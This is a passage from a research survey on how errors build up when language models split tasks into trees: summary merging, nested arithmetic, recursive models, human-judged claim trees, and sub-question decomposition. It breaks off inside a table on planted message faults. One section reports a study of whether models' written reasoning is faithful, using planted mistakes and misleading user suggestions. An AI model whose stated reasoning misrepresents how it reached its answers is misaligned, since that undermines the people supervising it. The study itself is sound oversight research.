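The ranking matches PRISMA's rather than AlignScore's. But the percentages for Extract with Support and plain merging are consistent with summaries of 22 claims each, so the two may differ by just three claims.

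Going back to the source can also make summaries less accurate. In *LongSumEval* (2026), a system revised summaries of long documents using passages it looked up. Revising all the summaries made them more complete but less accurate, apparently because the system added source material that didn't belong in that context. Revising only the summaries with low accuracy scores improved both completeness and accuracy.

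### Questions answered from merged and updated summaries

Miyazato, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *BookAsSumQA*, measured what summaries retain by asking questions about the book. GPT-4o mini read 30 older books in short chunks and recorded relationships, such as Joseph Sedley's romantic interest in Rebecca in *Vanity Fair*. A relationship's importance score rose each time it came up again, and GPT-4o mini wrote questions about those with high scores. Each method then produced a summary of at most 300 tokens for each of 14 aspects of the book, such as romance or crime. A model answered five questions per aspect from the matching summary. The scores below measure word overlap between its answers and the correct ones (ROUGE-1).

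| Method, with GPT-4o mini | All books | Under 20,000 words | 90,000 to 110,000 words | Over 200,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging | 22.49 | 25.66 | 21.95 | 20.50 |
| Updating | 21.90 | 24.81 | 21.68 | 19.88 |
| Looking up passages | 21.43 | 22.09 | 21.95 | 20.55 |

On long books, the score for updating fell by 4.9 points and the score for merging by 5.2. Updating takes more than ten times as many rewrites for the longest books as for the shortest, while the tree of merges hardly gets deeper. If each rewrite lost a fixed share of the facts, updating should have fallen much further than merging.

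But the test isn't well suited to revealing that kind of loss. The summary length was fixed, so both methods had to leave out far more of a long book than of a short one, which may have mattered more than the number of steps. The questions also tend to be about recurring relationships, which the model has many chances to put back into a running summary. And the books are in the public domain, so the models may have already known some answers.

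Merging scored slightly higher when the model was given a specific aspect to look for. With general summaries, the two methods scored almost the same for GPT-4o mini (20.65 and 20.63), and updating scored higher for Llama 3.1 8B (20.72 to 19.86). Merging probably did better with a specific aspect because each leaf task could pick out the relevant material from its own chunk, whereas each update had to handle both the chunk and the running summary.

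### Trees built around a question

*DTCRS* (Luo, Jian and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about documents using a summary tree whose shape depends on the question. A model writes a table of contents and uses it to judge whether the question needs information from several sections. If so, the model splits the question into sub-questions. A program groups the document's chunks by how close they are to each sub-question, the model summarizes each group, and the process repeats on the summaries. To answer, the system searches all levels at once, including the original chunks.

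They compared this with RAPTOR and with plain retrieval. RAPTOR, an earlier method, groups similar chunks and builds the same tree whatever the question. Plain retrieval looks up chunks without a tree.

| Test | Plain retrieval | Fixed tree (RAPTOR) | Tree built for the question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers (QASPER, F1) | 51.3 | 55.7 | 58.5 |
| Articles and stories (QuALITY, accuracy) | 62.8 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
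| Books and scripts (NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L) | 26.5 | 25.0 | 26.0 |

Trees didn't help on NarrativeQA, whose questions mostly ask for a single fact, such as who a character is. The same division appears within the research papers. When GPT-4o mini built a tree for every question, its score on questions that require combining material rose from 13.0 with plain retrieval to 22.9, but its score on questions answered by a single passage fell from 29.6 to 28.0. The full system, which builds trees only when needed, scored 41.3 on the single-passage questions. That is hard to explain, since it should answer most of them by plain retrieval.

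Luo and colleagues also counted where the system found its evidence. An average tree had 252 chunks of source text, about four summaries at height 1 and one at height 2. The chunks supplied 75% of the evidence, height 1 supplied 20% and height 2 supplied 4%, so a summary supplied far more evidence on average than a chunk. In RAPTOR's trees, 54 summaries at height 1 supplied about the same share as the four here, so most of the 54 were probably redundant.

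A summary can sometimes be more useful than any single chunk below it. *Tree Navigation Without LLM Summaries* (2026) compared answers based on one summary alone with answers based on the best chunk alone, using 115 questions from QuALITY. Answers from the summary were correct 55.7% of the time, and answers from the chunk 50.4%. Only 26 questions were answered correctly from one source but not the other, and the summary was the better source for 16 of them, so its advantage could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that gathering scattered information can make up for what a merge leaves out.

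### Trees compared with a single pass

The clearest evidence that merging adds errors comes from texts that fit easily in the model's context window. Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o summarize five to ten documents at a time, usually a few thousand words in total. On every dataset, summaries made from the full text in one prompt were more faithful than those made by merging or updating.

The results for books are less clear. In Ou and Lapata's results, plain merging with the 8B model had a lower AlignScore than a single pass, by 6.4 points on court documents and 4.9 on books. With the 70B model, the gaps shrank to 1.3 and 0.1. The better model evidently added fewer errors when it merged, or made more in a single pass. On PRISMA, merging always scored higher, by 2.8 to 7.0 points. Part of that lead on court documents comes from cutting the single-pass input to fit the 128,000-token window, which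 removed roughly a sixth of an average set. An average book lost only a few percent, yet merging still led by 4.6 and 7.0 points on books, so the models did not make good use of the text even when they could read nearly all of it at once.

*NexusSum* (Kim and Kim, 2025) reports a much larger gap. Its system rewrites dialogue as prose, summarizes each chunk, joins the results and compresses them in several rounds. On 17 books, it scored 70.7 on BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning to a reference summary, compared with 46.4 for a single pass by the same model, Mistral Large. The books averaged 159,000 tokens, so the single pass probably lost part of many of them. BERTScore also doesn't measure faithfulness, because a summary can closely resemble the reference and still get a major plot point wrong.

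Summarizing a book in a single pass also has problems. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) found faithfulness scores between 0.151 and 0.674 for sentences in summaries of book-length texts, depending on the model and the kind of sentence. These scores are much lower than those for short texts. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote better summaries with the full text than from memory. However, some of Gemini's summaries of the *Divine Comedy* were incomplete, as it tended to summarize chapter by chapter and the poem has many chapters.

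Splitting can also be worth some loss of quality if it saves money. In *SPD-RAG*, Akay, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked 102 questions about sets of financial reports or research papers, each 200,000 to 250,000 tokens long. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 out of 100 with everything in one prompt. A system that gave each document to a cheaper model and had Gemini 2.5 Pro merge the findings scored 58.1 at 38% of the cost, and ordinary retrieval scored 33.0. The cheaper model searched each document rather than reading it in full, so the merge may not have caused the ten-point loss.

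A tree is therefore most useful when the source exceeds the model's context window, when the model handles long inputs poorly, or when the answer draws on many parts of the source and the model is told what to look for in each task. For a text that a strong model can easily read in one go, merging is more likely to add errors than to prevent them. Most of these comparisons used models from 2024 and 2025, and current models can probably read longer texts reliably in a single pass.

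### Evidence on further levels

None of these results shows that a second or third level adds more errors than the first. Wan and colleagues tried merging summaries in pairs, which takes three levels for five documents, and merging all of them at once. Both methods were less faithful than a single pass, so even one level of merging reduced faithfulness. Ou and Lapata kept chunk and merge sizes fixed in their main comparison. Akay and colleagues designed their system to merge over several levels, but the findings always fit into one merge. Claude 2's steady score with larger chunks is also weak evidence about depth, since a model that can read 88,000 tokens could probably merge 93 short summaries at once.

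Comparing books of different lengths doesn't help much either, because the summary of a longer book must also leave out more. To isolate the effect of depth, researchers would have to combine fewer summaries in each merge while keeping the book and the length of the final summary the same.

Extra steps coincided with better results in two cases. Kim and Kim tested their system on film scripts with and without the final rounds of compression, and the compression raised BERTScore from 62.1 to 65.7. It also brought the summaries closer in length to the reference summaries, which may account for the gain. *IOAgent* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses slow file access on supercomputers. Llama 3 70B merged four partial diagnoses, either all at once or in pairs over two levels. The single merge dropped an important access pattern, a specific recommendation and the references for both, while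 the pairwise merges kept the main points of all four diagnoses. This is one example with a fairly weak model, but in it, merging everything at once lost more information than adding a second level did.

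## Arithmetic and function trees with checkable sub-answers

A program can compute the correct value of every node in an arithmetic tree. When a model summarizes a book, people or other models have to judge how much each level of the tree lost. Researchers can also set the depth of an arithmetic tree exactly, by adding layers of brackets. The final answer is a single number at any depth, so a deeper tree doesn't have to leave more out.

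In (2 + 3) × (4 + 1), the sub-answers 5 and 5 contain everything the multiplication needs. Tasks like this mostly avoid errors from omission and missing context, leaving wrong sub-answers and merges that misuse correct ones. But because one wrong number usually makes the final answer wrong, arithmetic is mainly a test of the every-node formula and provides little evidence about how well summaries preserve single facts.

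### GPT-3 on nested expressions

In about 2021, EleutherAI, a research group known for its open language models, ran early experiments of this kind to see whether factored cognition could work with a real model. They used GPT-3, which often got even simple sums wrong when it had to answer in one step. The scores are now outdated, but few later experiments have varied depth so directly.

A program generated expressions that alternated multiplication with addition or subtraction. At depth d, the model had to carry out at least d operations one after another. In the step-by-step version, GPT-3 saw ten worked examples and then rewrote each new expression one operation at a time, in this style:

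```
(3 + (7 - 2) * 4) * 6
= (3 + 5 * 4) * 6
= (3 + 20) * 6
= 23 * 6
= 138
```

The step-by-step version is a chain in a single text rather than a task tree with separate contexts, since the model could look back at every earlier line. In the direct version, GPT-3 wrote only the final value. A third version put spaces before the answer, so the model had as many steps of computation as in the step-by-step version but wrote no intermediate results.

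| Depth | Step by step | Direct | Direct, with spaces | Malformed step-by-step responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 13.90% | 4.50% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 2.75% | 25.75% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 1.45% | 46.25% |

Working in steps was about four times as accurate as answering directly at depth 1, and nearly eleven times as accurate at depth 3. Errors accumulated with depth, but direct answers got worse even faster. The spaces didn't help, so the benefit must have come from the written intermediate values, not the extra computation.

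If every level had the same success rate as the first, accuracy would be 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. GPT-3 did worse, and formatting errors may be the main reason. EleutherAI counted a response as malformed if it had the wrong number of steps or a step that a program couldn't parse, often because of unbalanced brackets. If no malformed response ended in the right answer, accuracy on the rest would be 69%, 53% and 32% at depths 1, 2 and 3, close to the 69%, 48% and 34% that a constant rate implies. That assumption is probably too strict, because a response that skips a step can still be right. Larger numbers at greater depths may also have made the arithmetic harder.

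EleutherAI also measured the share of steps that were wrong. It was 34%, 59% and 80% at the three depths, almost the same as the share of wrong final answers. But if 80% of steps had gone wrong independently, almost no answer at depth 3 would have been right. The measure probably includes steps that only repeated an earlier mistake, so it can't serve as e, the error rate per step, in the formulas.

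### Functions that branch

EleutherAI's other arithmetic task comes closer to a real task tree. It defined three functions, in which h uses g twice and g uses f twice. With the terms rearranged, one published set is:

```
h(x) = 2 * g(x - 3) + g(x + 3)
g(x) = 2 * f(x - 1) + 5 * f(x + 2)
f(x) = 4 * (x + 2) + 4 * (x - 1)
```

To evaluate h(1), GPT-3 first had to list the calls it needed, g(4) and g(−2). A program then sent each call to GPT-3 as a separate task, and GPT-3 combined the results in another prompt. If f, g and h correspond to depths 1, 2 and 3, their trees have one, three and seven calls. The last two columns of the table are based on the 22.0% success rate at depth 1, applied to each level in the first of these columns and to each call in the second.

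| Depth | With the tree | Direct | Expected at 22% per level | Expected at 22% per call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.0% | 2.8% | | |
| 2 | 5.7% | 0.6% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0025% |

Measured accuracy falls by a roughly constant factor per level and stays far above the prediction for independent calls. That prediction drops faster because the number of calls roughly doubles with each level and all of them normally have to be right. One likely explanation for the gap is that the errors clustered. Both calls to f use the same coefficients, so an easy f makes both easier. Sometimes the two calls are identical, as in one published prompt where h(x) is 5 * g(x + 2) + 2 * g(x + 2).

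Three depths are too few to determine the shape of either curve. The last result, 0.9%, is also only nine correct answers per thousand problems, so a few more or fewer would noticeably change the curve.

The errors in the published prompts raise a further doubt. In the prompt that shows GPT-3 how to combine sub-answers, the first example says that f(5) = 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. Two other examples also replace wrong sub-answers with correct ones (−5 with −36, and 36 with 316). The remaining two have wrong intermediate products but the right total, such as 35 + 38 = 76. The wrong values may be deliberate, meant to teach the model to correct them, but GPT-3 could just as easily have learned to ignore its sub-answers.

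The prompt for splitting has a similar problem. It defines g(x) in terms of f(x + 1) and f(x − 3), but its examples use f(x − 2) and f(x + 2). If these were the prompts GPT-3 received, its low scores on branched functions may partly reflect bad examples.

Splitting also did little for word problems. On MathQA, a set of five-option multiple-choice questions, GPT-3 scored 20.77% in one step and 22.48% in two, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suggests that its example solutions left out the hard part, working out what to calculate.

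### Splitting, solving and merging measured separately

Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) measured each kind of task separately in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. An overall score doesn't show which kind failed. In their method, Llama 3 70B decides whether a problem is simple enough to solve. If it isn't, the model splits it into smaller problems, which it may split again, and later merges the answers. A subproblem can use another subproblem's answer, so the structure is not always a strict tree.

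Their main task was to take the letter at a given position in each word of a list and join the letters in order. A program can check every sub-answer, as it can in arithmetic. They ran 100 lists of each length, once with examples of the same task in the prompts and once with examples of only other tasks.

| Words in list | Solving, same-task examples | Merging, same-task examples | Final answer, same-task examples | Solving, other examples | Merging, other examples | Final answer, other examples |
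| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| 70 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| 90 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.11 |

Splitting was perfect except on 90-word lists with same-task examples, where it scored 0.94. These splits were easy, since each subproblem repeated the original instruction with a shorter list.

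The weakest step depended on the examples and the length of the list. With examples of other tasks, merging became the weakest step on the two longest lists, falling to 0.81. The top merge also had to copy the most letters, so depth may not be the cause. With same-task examples, solving was the weakest step at 90 words. The model made only about 10 calls for each 90-word list, against about 20 for a 50-word list, so it must have given each leaf task many more words.

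Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues calculate overall accuracy by multiplying the success rates for splitting, solving and merging at every node. Their figures allow a rough check. When given examples of other tasks, the model made four calls for a 10-word list, which fits one split, two leaf tasks and one merge. The expected accuracy is 0.93² × 0.99, or 86%, and the measured accuracy was 85%. A 20-word list took ten calls, which fits three splits, four leaf tasks and three merges. The expected accuracy is 63%, and the measured accuracy was 71%. So the formula works fairly well here when each kind of task has its own error rate, though it somewhat underestimates accuracy for the larger tree.

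If every part has to be right, the same equation implies that splitting can help only when the chance of splitting and merging correctly exceeds the chance of solving the whole problem directly. Each part must also be easier than the whole. In the experiments, the direct method was to sample many step-by-step answers and choose the most consistent one. It was competitive on short lists, but splitting did better once lists reached somewhere between 10 and 20 words with examples of other tasks, or between 20 and 50 words with examples of the same task.

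### Errors carried upward and errors repaired

In one of the paper's examples, the model makes a mistake in a leaf task and the merge copies it into the final answer. The researchers write that this often happened, even though the merge prompt included the original problem and told the model to fix any mistakes it found. The model could have checked every letter against the list of words, but it couldn't spot a wrong letter without redoing the work of the leaf task.

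The example of a repair comes from another task, replacing each word in a list with its length and then reversing the list. The first subproblem was missing its data, so the second, which depended on it, also went wrong. The merge at the top still produced the right answer. A request to reverse a missing list is easy to recognize as a mistake, and the model also had the full original problem. According to Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues, the model ignored the sub-answers in such cases and solved the problem directly.

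This kind of repair requires the problem to be small enough to include in full at every merge, and it works only as well as the direct method. If the model split a long problem because it couldn't solve it in one step, a failed subproblem would leave the model with the same difficulty as before.

### Expressions deeper than the training data

A model can also be trained to solve nested problems, and it may then be given deeper ones than it saw in training. To study this, Zhiyuan He (2025) separated depth from length in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*. Length is the total number of operations, and depth is the number of operations in the longest series where each depends on the one before. An expression can therefore become longer without becoming deeper.

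He trained small GPT-2 models on Boolean expressions, which combine true and false values with AND, OR and NOT. The training expressions had at most five operations. On longer expressions of depth 4, accuracy varied between 66% and 86%, with no steady decline as length increased. At depth 7, it was close to 50% at every length, which is no better than guessing. Accuracy therefore fell more with extra depth than with extra length.

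The paper attributes this to the network's fixed number of layers, arguing that each layer can work out only one level of nesting. In one test, the correct value did appear in later layers for deeper expressions. But models with eight layers performed almost exactly as well as those with four, which is hard to explain if layers were the limit. It seems more likely that the models had learned to handle only the depths in their training data.

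The remedy is to run two trained models in a loop. A locator marks the innermost operations that are ready to compute, and a replacer computes them and copies everything else. For example, the loop turns (0 AND 1) OR 1 into 0 OR 1, and then into 1. The program cuts the expression at the locator's marks, so the replacer only handles short pieces. This should help with copying many brackets, which GPT-3 often got wrong.

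After training on depths up to 5, the loop scored 66.7% on Boolean expressions of depth 12, compared with 51.8% for a model that answered in one step. If a failed run still guesses right half the time, about a third of the loop's runs succeeded without guessing, so about 9% of the remaining runs failed at each level. On arithmetic with three-digit numbers, the one-step model's accuracy was near zero by depth 8, while the loop's declined more slowly. A loop without the separate locator and replacer also fell to zero by depth 8, so repeating a step is not enough if the step is unreliable.

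Zhiyuan He notes that the loop's accuracy didn't fall exponentially and suggests that errors in different rounds were related. Some errors on Boolean expressions also don't change the result, since 0 AND x is 0 whether or not the model got x right.

### Models trained to call and return

The loop still works on one shared expression. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) describe a model that can instead call itself. Each call opens a new context containing only the subproblem, and each return passes only the answer back to the parent. They prove that deep recursion can carry out computations that would otherwise need an exponentially longer context. The proof assumes the model makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how errors accumulate.

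In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the design on functions such as add(sum_of_squares(2, 3), double(4)), with whole-number results reduced to their last digit. They trained two small models on the same calculations. One read the record of all calls and returns, and the other read only the context of the current call. Given enough training data, both were almost perfect on new expressions of the same kind.

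They then trained both models on records of at most 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones:

| Length relative to the training limit | Separate contexts | Complete record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 2.5 to 3 times | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
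| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The model that read the complete record soon did no better than guessing a digit. When the researchers instead varied recursion depth, with training limited to 10 levels, its accuracy fell steadily as depth increased. The model with separate contexts remained highly accurate, even on calculations more than twice as deep as any in its training data.

Some of the model's errors on the longest records came from individual contexts longer than any it had trained on. Without those cases, accuracy in the last row rises from 76.4% to 85.0%. The paper's worked example divides a record of 100 tokens into 11 pieces, so a record five times the training limit would have over 300. With that many pieces, an error rate of about 0.05% per piece is enough to make 15% of the answers wrong.

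To find out why the other model failed, Yang and colleagues built training sets in which an irrelevant value in the complete record always matched the answer. In one set, that value was the result of a deeply nested call. When the researchers then made the two values differ, the model that read the complete record was right 7.0% of the time and copied the nested result 92.7% of the time. The model with separate contexts had no access to that value from the top-level call, and it scored 87.3%.

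Each call to these functions contains all the information the model needs, so the rest of the record can only mislead it. The results are therefore encouraging for deep trees of self-contained subproblems, but they don't carry over to book summaries, because a chapter of a novel depends on what happens in other chapters.

### Putting an expression into words

In practice, models often pass subproblems and answers to each other in ordinary language. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nested structure is preserved when passed this way. One model turned an arithmetic expression into a word problem without mathematical symbols, and another had to recover the expression from the text alone. Neither model had to calculate the result. A program then checked whether the recovered expression was equivalent to the original. The study covered every pairing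 of 16 models on 2,450 expressions with two to eight operations and depths from 2 to 6.

The best pair, with GPT-5 writing and Gemini 3.1 Pro reading, preserved 92.9% of the expressions. Performance depended heavily on which model had which role. Gemma 3 27B was much better at reading nested structures than at describing them. It recovered 64.8% of the expressions that Gemini 3.1 Pro had written, but when they switched roles, Gemini recovered only 4.4%.

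Suau and colleagues gave each word problem to all 16 readers to determine whether the writer or the reader caused each failure. If at least one reader recovered the original expression, they concluded that the text was sound and attributed any failures to the readers. If none did, they attributed the failures to the writer. By this rule, writers caused at least 73.6% of all failures.

That figure depends on the mix of models, because the weaker writers failed so often. The smallest one produced an acceptable text only 20% of the time, and it usually failed by breaking the format rules. For the four strongest writers, readers instead caused 60% to 97% of the failures. Many of those readers were small models, so the result doesn't mean that strong models mostly misread each other. The rule can also understate the writers' share of failures, since one lucky reading of an ambiguous text counts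 as proof that it was clear.

Larger expressions were harder to pass on. Accuracy for the strongest writers fell from 88% with three operations to 71% with eight, which fits a constant loss of about 4% per operation. For open-weight writers with at least 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 64% with two operations to 13% with eight, while a constant loss per operation would have given 17%. These figures combine expressions of different depths, so they show how accuracy changed with the number of operations rather than the number of levels.

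Trees of the same depth and size also differed in difficulty depending on their shape, which a formula based on depth alone cannot capture. An expression like ((A + B) − C) × D is easy to tell as a story because each event changes the current total. In A × (B − (C + D)), the writer has to make clear that B − (C + D) is a separate quantity, and accuracy was lower for expressions with this shape.

Suau and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so current systems may do better in normal use. After training on about 3,600 examples with the same operations but different numbers and letters, all ten open-weight models wrote clearer problems than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without that training. Training on an unfamiliar set of operations helped less, with gains of up to 17 percentage points.

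Much of the loss came from writing the expressions in prose. Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters recovered 85% to 88% of expressions from exact notation, 18 to 20 percentage points more than from the best writer's word problems. Suau and colleagues recommend such notation whenever the receiving model can read it. Exact notation is easy to use for arithmetic, but there is no equivalent for a chapter summary.

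## Claim trees and sub-questions: which sub-answers were hard to use

Someone has to read a claim about a text to decide whether the evidence supports it, whereas a program can check a sum. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought tested whether people could judge such claims in small steps. The judges and the experts who built the trees were all people, so the results show where this kind of work is hard but not how well a language model does it.

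An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then wrote subclaims to support the root claim, whether it was true or false, and attached short quotations from the review to each subclaim. Another expert added quotations to rebut each step.

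Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the tree, and estimated either how likely a subclaim was given its quotations, or how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step. Ought accepted a tree only if every step passed, the same condition as in the every-node formula.

Ought called these depth-2 trees. In depth-1 trees, the quotations supported the root claim directly, and at depth 0 the judges saw only the claim. Ought measured depth in layers of evidence, so even a depth-2 tree has only one level of composition.

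| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Ought built 51 trees and analyzed the 49 that had enough judgments at every step, though the counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so even 0.69 is a modest result.

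The results don't show that depth 2 is better than depth 1. Ought looked at the data before choosing the rule for passing a step, and it chose that rule separately for each depth. Under two other rules it tried, accuracy at depth 2 was 0.59 and 0.55. The experts had also picked claims that suited depth-2 trees, and some depth-2 judges saw more text than any depth-1 judge.

### False claims that the judges accepted

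To study the errors, Ought used a more lenient rule than the one behind the table. Under this lenient rule, the judges wrongly accepted nine false claims at depth 2. In eight of the nine trees, the judges did not notice that key evidence was missing, and in eight, a single step was too complex. Seven trees had both problems.

One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The other expert couldn't point this out because a rebuttal had to be a quotation, and the review had no sentence to quote about a missing connection.

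Quotations could also mislead when they were accurate. To support the claim that a film is about "high-school activists", an expert quoted the phrases "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Someone who reads only these phrases could reasonably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentions elsewhere that one is a college graduate. Ought describes such cases with probabilities, where S is the claim, q the quotation and t the full text:

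```
P(S | q)    > 0.6
P(S | q, t) < 0.1
```

The evidence against the claim was spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could have only 200. This is the same problem as the "hand" in *Pride and Prejudice*, and having more judges read the same quotations won't help.

### True claims that the judges rejected

The judges also rejected 12 true claims under the lenient rule. In six of these trees, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. One review describes how Ruth, a decent person, puts up with a racist at work, a driver whose truck spews smoke and a stranger who spoils the plot of her book. The paragraph as a whole is positive about the film, but a few short quotations can't convey that because no single sentence reveals much about the film's quality.

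Ought expected larger trees to help because they have room for more of the indirect evidence, but each added step is another chance to reject a true claim. The trees averaged 4.2 steps, and half of the true claims were accepted, so each step passed about 85% of the time if the steps were independent. At that rate, a tree with 20 steps would accept fewer than 4% of true claims. Larger trees would need much more reliable steps or a less strict rule. Better preparation might provide some of that reliability, because mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to eight of the 12 rejections.

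### Sub-questions answered in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a similar task in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their method, factored decomposition, has the model split a question into sub-questions, answer each in a separate context, and then answer the original question from the results. To decide whether The Shins formed before Paramore, it finds when each band formed (1996 and 2004) and compares the dates. A sub-question can also refer to the answer to an earlier one.

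The study compared this method with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and with a version in which the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single context. The test had 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model used the same base model as Claude 1.3, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer |
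| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions in one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions in separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

The last two columns show results from tests of whether the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. For the planted mistakes, the researchers had the model put an error into one step, rewrite the later steps and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may not have been relying on that step. Answering the sub-questions in separate contexts also protected the model from a user's wrong suggestion, because the sub-questions usually didn't include the suggestion.

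Faithfulness makes the reasoning easier to supervise, but it also makes a wrong sub-answer more likely to change the final answer. In the two thirds of cases where the final answer didn't change, the model may have corrected the planted mistake, or the mistake may not have mattered. The model may also have ignored the sub-answers and used what it already knew.

Separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points compared with a single context. Some sub-questions made no sense without the original question, and the model sometimes asked them again without fixing them. Occasionally the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without discussing the conflict.

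### What 700 wrong answers had in common

In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at how the final step fails. Their model broke a question into smaller ones, searched the web for each and wrote the sub-answers. It did this five times, and a final prompt combined the sub-answers from all five attempts. The researchers classified 700 wrong answers, 100 from each of seven datasets. The table shows averages across the seven datasets.

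| Cause | Average share of errors | Range across datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search found nothing relevant and the model made up a sub-answer | 24% | 8–35% |
| No attempt included the steps needed, or the model ignored good evidence | 17% | 4–39% |
| A true and a false sub-answer contradicted each other | 15% | 4–24% |
| The sub-answers supported a correct explanation, but the model wrote a wrong one | 14% | 8–20% |
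| The explanation was right, but the answer was wrong | 14% | 0–40% |
| The answer was acceptable after all, or the question was ambiguous | 21% | 6–39% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an error could have several causes. In the first two rows, the final step usually had no good sub-answer to work with. In the next three rows, it had at least some of what it needed, and these rows account for about as many errors as the first two.

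Contradictions were hard to settle because the final step saw only the sub-answers, not the evidence behind them. In one example, the sub-answers disagreed about the father of Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, and the model could only choose from memory. But when Yoran and colleagues supplied the retrieved evidence instead of the sub-answers, scores fell on five datasets and rose slightly on two. The evidence was probably less relevant on average than the answers drawn from it.

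These shares don't show which kinds of sub-answer were hardest to use. Made-up sub-answers may top the list only because they were common. To compare difficulty, researchers would also need to know how often the final step received each kind and still answered correctly.

### Missing passages and vague answers

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) came closer to separating these effects by replacing one step with a perfect version. The team built a system at Ought that answered questions about medical trials, such as how well patients followed their treatment. It picked the paragraph that seemed most relevant and answered from that paragraph alone.

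The system was right 53% of the time on this question. In 80% of its errors, it answered that the paper didn't mention the information when the paper did. All 51 of these errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. With a perfect choice of paragraph, accuracy rose to 77%, so paragraph choice accounted for about half of the errors and the answering step for the rest.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because a paragraph was unclear out of context. Adding explanations in brackets raised accuracy from 55% to 65% in identifying a paper's experiments, but lowered it from 61% to 54% on the question about treatment. More often, the system's answers were too vague. A paper might say that adherence was generally good and then give figures, and the system would repeat only the general statement. Examples of good answers fixed much of this and raised accuracy from 61% to 70%.

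Like the subtask that returns only its smallest number, the answering step left out the figures because its input didn't indicate that they mattered. The answer "adherence was good" is true, but it is of little use to a composition task that compares trials.

### Correct sub-answers that don't add up

A model can also fail to answer the main question when each sub-answer is correct and clear. Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Press and colleagues that a model that could answer all the sub-questions still got the main question wrong about 40% of the time. Letting the model reason step by step narrowed this "compositionality gap", and having it ask and answer follow-up questions narrowed it further.

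Sub-answers often leave out how facts are related. *IterSynth* (2026) describes a research agent whose running summary sometimes recorded two entities and their attributes but not how they were connected. The agent then drew the wrong conclusion, even though it had found everything it needed. The example of the film banned in China is similar, because the subclaims covered both the politics and the reviewer's excitement but didn't connect them.

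Good sub-questions don't prevent this either. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) studied systems that turn questions into database queries. Human annotators judged 250 of 258 sub-questions to be relevant and logically correct, and 76 of the 82 original questions had only valid sub-questions. Bad sub-questions are therefore unlikely to be the main source of wrong queries. But the annotators checked each sub-question separately, and a set of valid sub-questions can still be incomplete or in the wrong order.

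### Tests with planted faults

The most direct way to test whether a final step notices a bad sub-answer is to plant one. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, did this in more than 29,000 runs with three recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The agents worked on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work. One agent gathered evidence and passed it to others, which checked it and made the final decision. A program altered some of the messages on the way.

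A failure counted as silent if the agents carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and then failed the task. The next table covers faults in the evidence passed to the checking or deciding agent.

| Fault in the evidence | Share of failures that were silent |
| --- | --- |
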